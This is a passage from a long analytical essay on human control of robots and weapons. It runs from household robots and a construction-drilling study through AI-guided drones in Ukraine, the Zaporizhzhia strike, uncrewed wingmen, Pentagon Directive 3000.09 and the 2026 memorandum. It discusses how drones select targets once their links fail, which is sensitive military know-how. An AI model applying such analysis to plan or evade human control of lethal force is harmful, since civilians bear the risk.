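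NVIDIA published such a model for humanoid robots, GR00T N1, in March 2025. NVIDIA trained it on teleoperated demonstrations, videos of people and simulated data, then tested it on household and industrial tasks with a real humanoid. It succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average when trained on all the demonstrations for those tasks, and in 42.6% when trained on a tenth of them. An older imitation method scored 46.4% and 10.2% under the same conditions. Later models have probably improved on this, but a robot that fails about one attempt in four still needs a person nearby.

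If a robot of this kind breaks something, the operators who recorded the demonstrations are unlikely to be at fault. They may have worked months earlier, on different objects, without knowing how the company would use the recordings. The developers could not have predicted the particular failure either. But they chose the demonstrations and the tests, and if the robot dropped one cup in ten during testing, the company should expect it to drop cups in customers' kitchens too.

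Some home robots still use teleoperation when their AI model cannot do a job. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, with deliveries planned for 2026. Owners can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely for chores it has not learned, and 1X can use these sessions to train later versions. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

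An owner watching a robot may not be able to tell whether an employee or the model is controlling it, but the difference matters after an accident. If an employee was steering, the employer would normally have to pay for the employee's carelessness, whereas if the model was in control, the claim would be about a defective product. Yang and colleagues' survey about imagined household robots suggests that owners may not feel much difference.

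### Three ways to drill a hole

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) makes a rare comparison of control modes on the same robot. The two-armed robot drilled into a concrete plate, placed a bracket and fastened screws. In teleoperation, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled both arms. In semi-autonomous drilling, the person chose the spot and brought the drill near it, the robot lined up the drill and made the hole, and the person then withdrew the drill. In the automated mode, the robot followed fixed rules with nobody correcting it.

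Ten novices made 100 attempts at each task in each of the two modes that needed an operator, and the robot made 100 by itself. The success rates were:

| Task | Teleoperation | Semi-autonomy | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

Teleoperation did so badly on the last two tasks largely because the operator had to turn an arm round to reach the far side of the plate. Successful drilling took an average of 92.5 seconds with teleoperation, 38.7 with semi-autonomy and 15.0 with automation. In a questionnaire, operators rated the workload of teleoperated drilling at 61.7 out of 100 and that of semi-autonomous drilling at 32.9.

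Chen and colleagues then made drilling harder by changing the lighting, hiding part of the target or moving things about in the workspace.

| Condition | Semi-autonomy | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| A quarter of the target hidden | 81% | 91% |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Half of the target hidden | 77% | 56% |
| Robot's own arm in the way | 75% | 47% |
| Three-quarters of the target hidden | 73% | 33% |

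The automated robot could not replan when its cameras misjudged the target, whereas the operators could look again, correct the position and retry. Automation was therefore the better choice when conditions matched the designers' expectations, and a human operator became worthwhile as conditions departed from them.

Chen and colleagues also measured the person's share of the task by dividing the number of steps the person controlled by the total. In the main experiment the person controlled three of the five drilling steps, a score of 0.6. In a separate experiment the score was also 0.6, but the person's three steps included the fine alignment and not the withdrawal of the drill. The average hole tilted by 12.2°, compared with 2.2° in the main experiment, and the success rate was 72%, compared with 82%. The two experiments also had different rules about recovering from errors, which may explain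 some of the gap. But the tilt suggests that which steps a person controls matters more than how many, and neither a single number for "human involvement" nor a single level of automation shows which steps those are.

An operator could press the override to replace the robot's plan with his own movements, but the software still limited their force and speed. The emergency stop overrode both the operator and the software. It took about 0.12 seconds to act, during which a tool moving at the contact speed limit of 8 centimetres a second would travel about one centimetre.

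The robot worked only in a laboratory mock-up, not at height on a real façade. The operators had 35 minutes of briefing and familiarisation plus three practice attempts at each task, so experienced operators would probably do much better at teleoperation. Chen and colleagues applied the disturbances only to drilling and did not repeat the teleoperated trials under them. They also defined success generously, counting any measurable hole if the drill did not jam, trigger a safety stop or run out of time. Even under normal conditions, the automated robot's successful holes averaged 15 mm from the mark, which could be too far for a bracket whose screw holes have to line up.

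## Armed drones and the choice of targets, 2001 to 2026

In the drilling experiments, which steps a person controlled mattered more than how many. With an armed drone, the most important step is choosing the target. Software can navigate, hold the camera steady and fly the last kilometre while a person still decides what to attack. People can also plan the whole mission but let the software choose the target.

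### The Predator's crew

The US Air Force first test-fired a missile from a Predator in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October. The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven surveillance aircraft. A pilot flew it by satellite link from a ground station, often on another continent, while a sensor operator in the next seat worked the camera.

The crew found a vehicle or building on the video and asked a commander for permission to attack. The pilot then fired, and the sensor operator held a laser on the target because the missile steered towards the reflected light. If a child came into view, the operator could redirect the missile by moving the laser to empty ground, provided enough flight time remained.

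An autopilot held the Predator's height and heading, and if the satellite link failed, the aircraft followed a route that the crew had stored. Signal delay made it risky to land by satellite, so a second crew near the runway handled take-off and landing by direct radio. The software had no part in choosing targets, so the Predator was a teleoperated weapon with some automated flying.

Even so, the person who fired was not always the one who had misjudged the target. In February 2010 a Predator crew watched three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for hours and reported that they carried almost only men of fighting age. American helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed up to 23 civilians. The army's investigators blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting, among other failures, and the American commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers. The helicopter pilots had relied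 on what other people saw on a screen. But people made every judgement in the chain, so investigators could work out who had made each one.

### A drone that searched alone

The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is older than the armed Predator and leaves more to the machine. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy has been able to find and destroy radars since the early 1990s and is arguably an autonomous weapon.

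Before launching a Harpy, people choose the area and the kinds of radar signal that count as a target. The Harpy then circles, searches for a matching signal and dives at the source. Nobody picks the individual radar or confirms the attack. The acoustic torpedo of 1943 worked on a similar principle, but its crew aimed it at a ship, whereas the Harpy's crew may launch it before any radar has been switched on.

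The Harpy's targets are fairly predictable, because few civilian objects give off the same signals as an air-defence radar. An officer who knows which radars are in the area has a fair idea of what the Harpy might hit. But he doesn't know what will be next to the radar when the Harpy strikes. The Harpy can't provide this information, because the radar's signal is the same even if the enemy has parked it beside a hospital.

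The Harpy selected its own targets, but its manufacturer later developed the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can pick the target and call off the attack. Armies did not move step by step from teleoperation to autonomy, and the targets easiest to recognise were among the first they left to machines.

### What a drone does when its link fails

The Taliban could not jam a Predator's satellite link. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

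Armies can respond to jamming by finding another way to keep the person connected. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and others relay signals to one another. The cable's weight reduces the drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry. Even so, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that both sides had struggled to apply machine learning at the front and had switched to producing more fibre-optic drones. Jamming therefore makes it harder to leave decisions with a person, but it does not force an army to hand them to a machine.

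The alternative is to let software on board make whatever decisions remain after the link fails. Roughly, it can do one of three things:

| When the link fails, the drone | Who selects the target | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aborts, by returning, landing or crashing | Nobody, because there is no attack | No attack to stop |
| Continues to a target that a person marked | The person who marked it | Nobody, until the link returns |
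| Searches for an object of a type it was trained to recognise | The software, within limits that people set before launch | Nobody, until the link returns |

Only searching changes who selects the target. A drone that continues is much like Whitehead's torpedo, which nobody could recall but somebody had aimed at a particular ship. Searching appeals to militaries even without jamming, because a drone that never needs a link emits no signal that could lead the enemy to its operator.

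A person's choice of a mobile target can also go out of date during the flight. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the targets that the commander approved. At 30 km/h, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain tanks that were never part of the formation.

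### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces on the government's side in Libya's civil war had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Just Security reports that the manufacturer, STM, disputed this description and says that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

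A drone can also attack without a data link after a person has marked its target, so the missing link does not show that the Kargu-2 selected targets itself. To show that, the panel would have needed to know the drone's settings on the day, or whether anybody had marked those convoys. The panel's report also did not clearly say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in this way. The report is better evidence that armies were interested in such weapons by 2020 than that software had chosen whom to kill.

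### Guidance for the last stage

The best-documented use of AI on attack drones in Ukraine is much narrower. The operator flies the drone, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then steers the drone for the last part of the flight, so it can still hit the target if jamming, which is often strongest there, cuts the link. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, relaying a Reuters report, quotes a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without this help.

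*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that such guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone has the same chance p of hitting, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average, which is five to ten without the guidance and fewer than two with it. This fits the study's finding that units now needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

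The agreement between those figures is limited reassurance, because both came from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The manufacturers had products to sell, and the study counts hits within a "reasonable radius", not only on an exact spot. CSIS is independent of both groups but did not run its own trial.

The study also shows that the technology was rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The journalist's newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones.

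Last-stage guidance is meant to leave the choice of target with the operator, but the lock can shift to something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) reports that the software in Russia's cheap Molniya drone tracks contrast and movement but does not recognise types of object. If a bus passed behind the truck that the operator had marked, such software would have no way to detect whether its lock had moved to the bus.

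In that case, the operator would have selected the truck, but the weapon would have hit the bus because the software switched targets. The operator is not to blame for the switch, but he might be to blame for locking on near a busy road if he knew how often locks slip from one vehicle to another. He could know this only if someone had measured it and told him.

Better target-recognition software can lengthen the time in which nobody can intervene. The March 2025 study found that the range at which drones recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre on average, and two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If jamming cuts the link just after a drone locks on to a vehicle two kilometres away, the drone flies on for over a minute before it strikes. In that time, somebody could walk up to the vehicle,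 and the operator could not call off the attack.

### Spiderweb and the V2U

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from the front. Operators selected the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone could also adjust its course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate on impact.

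Ranking targets was a narrower task than selecting them, because planners had chosen the air bases months before and the operators were choosing among parked bombers. If a drone lost its link and went on to the bomber in front of it, a person had already made the important choice. It would have been different if a drone had flown off to look for aircraft elsewhere, but Ukraine has not claimed that any did. Autonomy was militarily useful mainly because a drone that lost its signal could still continue its mission.

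The evidence that machines select targets is stronger for the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Just Security dates to February 2025. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found that those from June and July 2025 had modems for a mobile-phone network. The think tank CSIS reports that those from October and November had no means of communicating with an operator, but still carried a camera and a computer that could recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. On this evidence, CSIS judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. In a study of Ukraine a year earlier, it had reported that such autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield.

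CSIS's report on Russia also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The report treats this as the group choosing its own target. That is possible, but Russia had not yet removed the modems, so an operator might have redirected the drones. C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components* adds that an operator can fly the V2U by video. The attack would have looked much the same from the ground in either case, so the later aircraft, which have no modem, are better evidence that V2Us choose their own targets.

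An army can also own a drone that can select targets but ban the use of that function. The American company Anduril makes the Altius, which can find, track and attack targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator still had to approve each attack. Someone who examined a crashed Altius could learn its capabilities but might not be able to tell which of them its owners allowed to be used.

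### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed three of them: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, an accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two deaths and nine injuries (Outlook India, 2026).

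The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, they believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. As the drone approached, its software picked the object to hit, probably the propane tanks, because developers had trained it to recognise tanks of that kind.

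The investigators thought this partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of them transmitted radio signals. This showed that nobody was steering them, but not that the software was choosing targets. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The more important evidence was on the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation, and code that the experts said showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

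All of this evidence came from the Ukrainian side, and Outlook India found no public confirmation from Russia. The reporters saw and photographed two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. Code can show what a drone was able to attack, but not which object it had selected on that approach, and the point of impact doesn't show this either because the drone missed. The propane tanks were therefore probably the target, but this has not been established.

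It is also uncertain whether this was the first case of its kind. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this depended on the findings being confirmed, which other reports left out. But CSIS had already written in April that Russia was continuing to deploy the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties".

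### Target or aim point?

Many headlines called the drone fully autonomous, including Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). On this reading, people chose a place and a type of object, and the software selected the propane tanks as a match. Nobody approved the attack or could have stopped it. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were making the decisions to strike.

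The other reading is that people had already selected the petrol station as the target and left the software to choose where on it to aim. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that the operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station. Choosing an aim point is a fairly ordinary job for guidance software. The Lancet can reportedly pick out a weak spot on a vehicle that its operator has chosen, and few people would say that the Lancet had selected the vehicle.

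Russian sources give this reading some support. In *Следом прилетает ракета* (2026), published by the state-owned site Украина.ру a week after the strike, the military analyst Alexei Leonkov described a deliberate campaign to cause fuel shortages by attacking petrol stations within 100 kilometres of the front. If he is right, people had chosen petrol stations as a class of target well before the drones took off. But Leonkov also said that the attacking drones received target data in real time, which does not fit a drone without an antenna, so he may have been describing other attacks.

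The disagreement partly depends on how far from the petrol station the software would have accepted a match. If the drone could attack only within the forecourt, the operator had effectively chosen the target. If it would have dived at any propane tank on its way, such as one behind a restaurant, the software was choosing between targets that the operator had never considered. News reports of the investigation do not mention such a limit. Based on those reports, it seems that people selected the site and the software selected the object, so whether the weapon was "autonomous" depends on which of the two counts as the target.

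The answer matters a lot for the definitions that governments are negotiating, but probably less for blame. Either way, somebody sent an explosive drone to a petrol station beside people's homes, knowing that nobody could call it off, and somebody else had trained software to recognise objects that are common in civilian areas. Both could have foreseen that the drone might kill people living nearby, even if they could not have known that it would hit that wall.

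Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons depends on a machine making a choice that surprises the people who sent it. This drone seems to have done what the people who sent it wanted, except that it missed. No operator was watching the video in the last few seconds, when one might have seen people sheltering and turned the drone away. An operator who saw them and carried on would have been much easier to blame.

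### How common such weapons are

By October 2026 both armies used last-stage guidance routinely. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic guidance of this kind, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. These launch figures are weak evidence of how often the guidance took over or whether it worked.

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not give the starting number, so the increase is hard to interpret. The ministry also said that Ukrainian forces used more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that a human still makes the decision to strike.

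The ministry had tested drones from seven companies. Each had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. This is a useful common test but a short one. If a drone's true success rate is p, it passes with probability

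3p² − 2p³,

which is 50% for a drone that hits only half the time and about 78% for one that hits 70% of the time. A pass therefore shows that the guidance can work, not how reliable it is, and nobody in the test was jamming or shooting as far as the ministry's account shows.

Manufacturers make bigger claims. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its guidance module makes hits two to five times as likely and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone, according to Hindustan Times. Even if the module only doubled the number of hits and added 20% to the cost, each hit would cost 40% less. Armies therefore have a strong reason to buy such modules even if the makers exaggerate somewhat.

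Far less is known about drones that search for targets. Three days before the Zaporizhzhia strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya there on a large scale. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advises the Ukrainian government, said in September that Russia was putting AI on its cheapest drone along the entire front. He also said that V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he explains that an operator can send such a drone in a certain direction to attack the first warehouse it detects.

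Beskrestnov was more cautious in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, which reports his view that both countries were at an early stage of testing autonomous target selection in combat. Both statements can be true if many Molniyas have some kind of AI but only a few choose their own targets. He has an obvious interest in alerting people to the danger, and outsiders have confirmed only a handful of wrecks.

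Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems that select targets independently, in Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, that such drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test two years earlier. If so, the test happened before Russia is known to have used the V2U, but the claim rests on his word.

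Some of what people call autonomy concerns decisions other than the choice of target. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of drones work out which of them strikes first. This changes who chooses the timing of an attack, but not necessarily who chooses the target. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones can chase and hit an incoming drone largely by themselves, but the defence ministry says an operator selects the target and gives the order to engage, according to Outlook India.

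There is good independent evidence that last-stage guidance is common, and reasonable evidence that Russia has used drones that choose objects by themselves. Nobody has published a reliable count of such drones, and it would be hard to make one. As Hindustan Times notes, a drone that continues to a marked target and one that picks its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in software and in what a person did before the attack, and investigators may be able to establish these differences only by reading a computer that survived the explosion.

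### Wingmen that take orders

The US Air Force is developing much larger machines, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. On 17 June 2026 it ordered two competing designs into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Hindustan Times reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at around $30 million each, about a third of the price of an F-35. By late September it had received the first two jets at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which crews had long flown Predators from.

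A Predator's pilot steered the aircraft or set its course. A pilot flying a fighter cannot also steer a second jet, so he gives the uncrewed one a tactical order and its software works out the turns, speed and height. In October the Air Force said that an F-22 pilot had given such orders to a YFQ-44A in flight and that the drone's software had carried them out. This is a form of the supervisory control that Ferrell and Sheridan described.

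The Air Force describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous, and its officials have said that a person will authorise any use of weapons. How much that person decides will depend on the wording of the orders, as it did with the bomb-disposal robot. A pilot who tells a wingman to keep a stretch of sky clear may have left the choice of target to the software, unless he has to approve the target first. Even then, he would be relying on the wingman's sensors during a fight to approve a target he might not be able to see. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down the British Tornado had a much simpler job and about a minute to decide.

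The Air Force has also separated the software from the aircraft so it can buy them from different companies. The YFQ-44A has switched in mid-flight between Anduril's own program and Shield AI's. One program might take more risks than the other in carrying out the same order from a pilot. If a wingman attacked the wrong aircraft, investigators would need a record of the order, the approval and which company's program was in control when the wingman fired.

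## Rules on human control of weapons, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in place since 2012, covers uncrewed wingmen and other American weapons that do part of their work by themselves. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the January 2023 revision as the directive's first major update. The directive binds only the American military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But people far outside the Pentagon use its definitions, and no treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet to replace them.

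### Three categories

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Category | What the weapon does once activated | Does it need approval from senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
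| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets with no further intervention | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal means such as jamming, against equipment |

Supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, so adding a stop button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight by itself. Most of the guided drones in Ukraine would fall into this category. So do missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. By that standard, the acoustic torpedo of 1943 might have been semi-autonomous only when no other vessel, such as a hospital ship, was near its target.

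The directive requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force, but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, time and kind of target, and then have no further part in the attack.

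An investigator could hardly prove that a level of judgment was inappropriate, but could find out whether the Pentagon had met several other requirements in the directive. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. The display must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and repeat relevant tests when the software changes.

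Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot batteries were doing roughly this job in 2003 when they shot down two allied aircraft, so experience gives little reason to think the exempted uses are safe.

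According to DefenseScoop (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps officials had classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waiver and thought the revision kept many of the policy's original weaknesses.

*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definitions, one of two wording changes in 2023 that drew less attention. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not mean that a program could be the operator.

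The other change, which may matter more on a jammed battlefield, is that the 2023 version dropped a design rule. The Department of Defense's 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its link did not select new targets. A drone designed to start searching when it lost contact would now count as autonomous and need a senior review, so the definitions still cover much of what the rule covered. But a tester can check a design rule like this by switching off the radio, whereas the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do.

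### The tanks that scattered

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the phrase "specific target group". The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group. It excludes types of target, so "any tank of this model" does not qualify.

This wording can be tested on Just Security's hypothetical drone swarm, which is sent to find a tank formation that has scattered since a reconnaissance aircraft saw it. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt the tanks individually, even inside the area they were sent to search.

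At launch, the weapon is clearly being used semi-autonomously, because an operator has selected a particular tank formation. The commander has approved an attack on those tanks, grouped together roughly where the reconnaissance aircraft saw them.

Whether the weapon remains semi-autonomous depends on how the drones recognise a tank. If the reconnaissance aircraft has followed each vehicle and passes on its position, the drones are still attacking the selected tanks, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the drones can recognise only the model of tank, they are attacking a type of target and the search is autonomous, even though nobody has changed the software or given a new order.

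A boundary on the search helps only if few other tanks are inside it. Suppose the formation had m tanks, which drive off in all directions at speed v, and other tanks of the same model are spread over the area at a density ρ. After a time t, the share of tanks in the search area that belong to the approved formation is

m / (m + ρπv²t²).

With ten tanks in the formation, a speed of 30 km/h and one other tank in every 50 square kilometres, the share is 96% after five minutes and 61% after 20 minutes. If the drones were equally likely to find any of the tanks, then after 20 minutes about four in ten of those they hit would be tanks the commander never approved as targets. The unapproved tanks might all be enemy tanks that are lawful to attack, but the same calculation applies if ρ is the density of tractors that the software mistakes for tanks.

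Even when a drone finds one of the original tanks, the attack may differ from the one the commander approved. He judged the danger to civilians for a formation in open country. If the tank has taken cover beside a farmhouse, somebody needs to judge that danger again, and the drone's software may recognise tanks but not farmhouses.

Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an attack as the commander intended must stop or request further input. This seems to mean that the swarm should request instructions from the brigade, or stop the attack if jamming has cut the link. A drone with a separate search mode also needs the senior review, even if the brigade planned to use only its semi-autonomous mode.

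The commander could instead have ordered the drones to destroy any tank of that model in a certain valley during the next half hour. This would be an order for an autonomous weapon, and he would have had to consider which other vehicles and people might be in the valley. Approving the formation and then letting the drones search results in much the same attack, but doesn't require him to consider those other vehicles and people first.

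### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have written one without announcing it.

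The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The definition sets no time limit, so an army that noticed a drone had hit the wrong building and corrected the software the next day could claim to have met it, even though nobody could have stopped the drone in time. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, privacy and surveillance at home, not attacks.

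Critics objected to both the aim and the deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to American weapons hitting American troops or the civilians of countries that host them. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to civil liberties.

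There is a reasonable case for revising the definitions regularly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that they should cover the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If one program picks out a building from satellite images and another assigns a missile to it, the missile may be simple and the important automation may be in the two programs. Just Security raises the same difficulty about AI agents that propose whole plans of attack to commanders. A commander who approves 50 such plans in an hour is formally in the loop for all of them, but has on average just over a minute to consider each.

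### From in the loop to on it

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document in June, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions. It also describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them, which would put people on the loop. It suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

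The same document warns against this. It tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, describes relying on AI alone as a serious moral and legal dilemma, and makes commanders responsible for the timing and effects of attacks and for obeying the law of war. However, it leaves the ethical guidelines for others to write.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. However, the official did not define a critical decision, and the statement about AI may not cover older automatic defences, which can choose among incoming missiles without machine learning.

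Outsiders have found nothing that contradicts the Pentagon's account of its current practice, at least for attack weapons. Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it mentioned projects that might produce one, including an armed robotic jet ski. Campaigners object less to what the Pentagon says it does now than to its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they think could permit almost anything. They want governments to require meaningful human control, the idea that philosophers have tried to define.

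On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to speed up the purchase and use of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command needs legislation from Congress. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Despite its name, the command will deal with all kinds of uncrewed machines, including many that people steer. Creating it does not by itself change who selects a target, but it could matter indirectly, because a command meant to get drones to troops quickly will have an interest in short reviews.

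The AI company Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon used on classified networks, tried to set its own limit by refusing contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as coercive and unprecedented. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The June memorandum then required agencies to prevent companies from disabling or altering, without government approval, any AI system the military relied on. The government argues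 that elected leaders and their officers should decide how to use weapons, and that a company is not accountable to voters. But a supplier may know better than an officer how often its model fails, and the memorandum leaves it less able to act on that knowledge.

### The text agreed in Geneva

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. A sea mine of the kind that delegates tried to limit in 1907 fits this definition fairly well, whereas the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

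Governments have discussed a common definition for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of a later meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and reported that the text was not yet public. Drafts from the preceding months show what the group was negotiating, though the final wording may differ.

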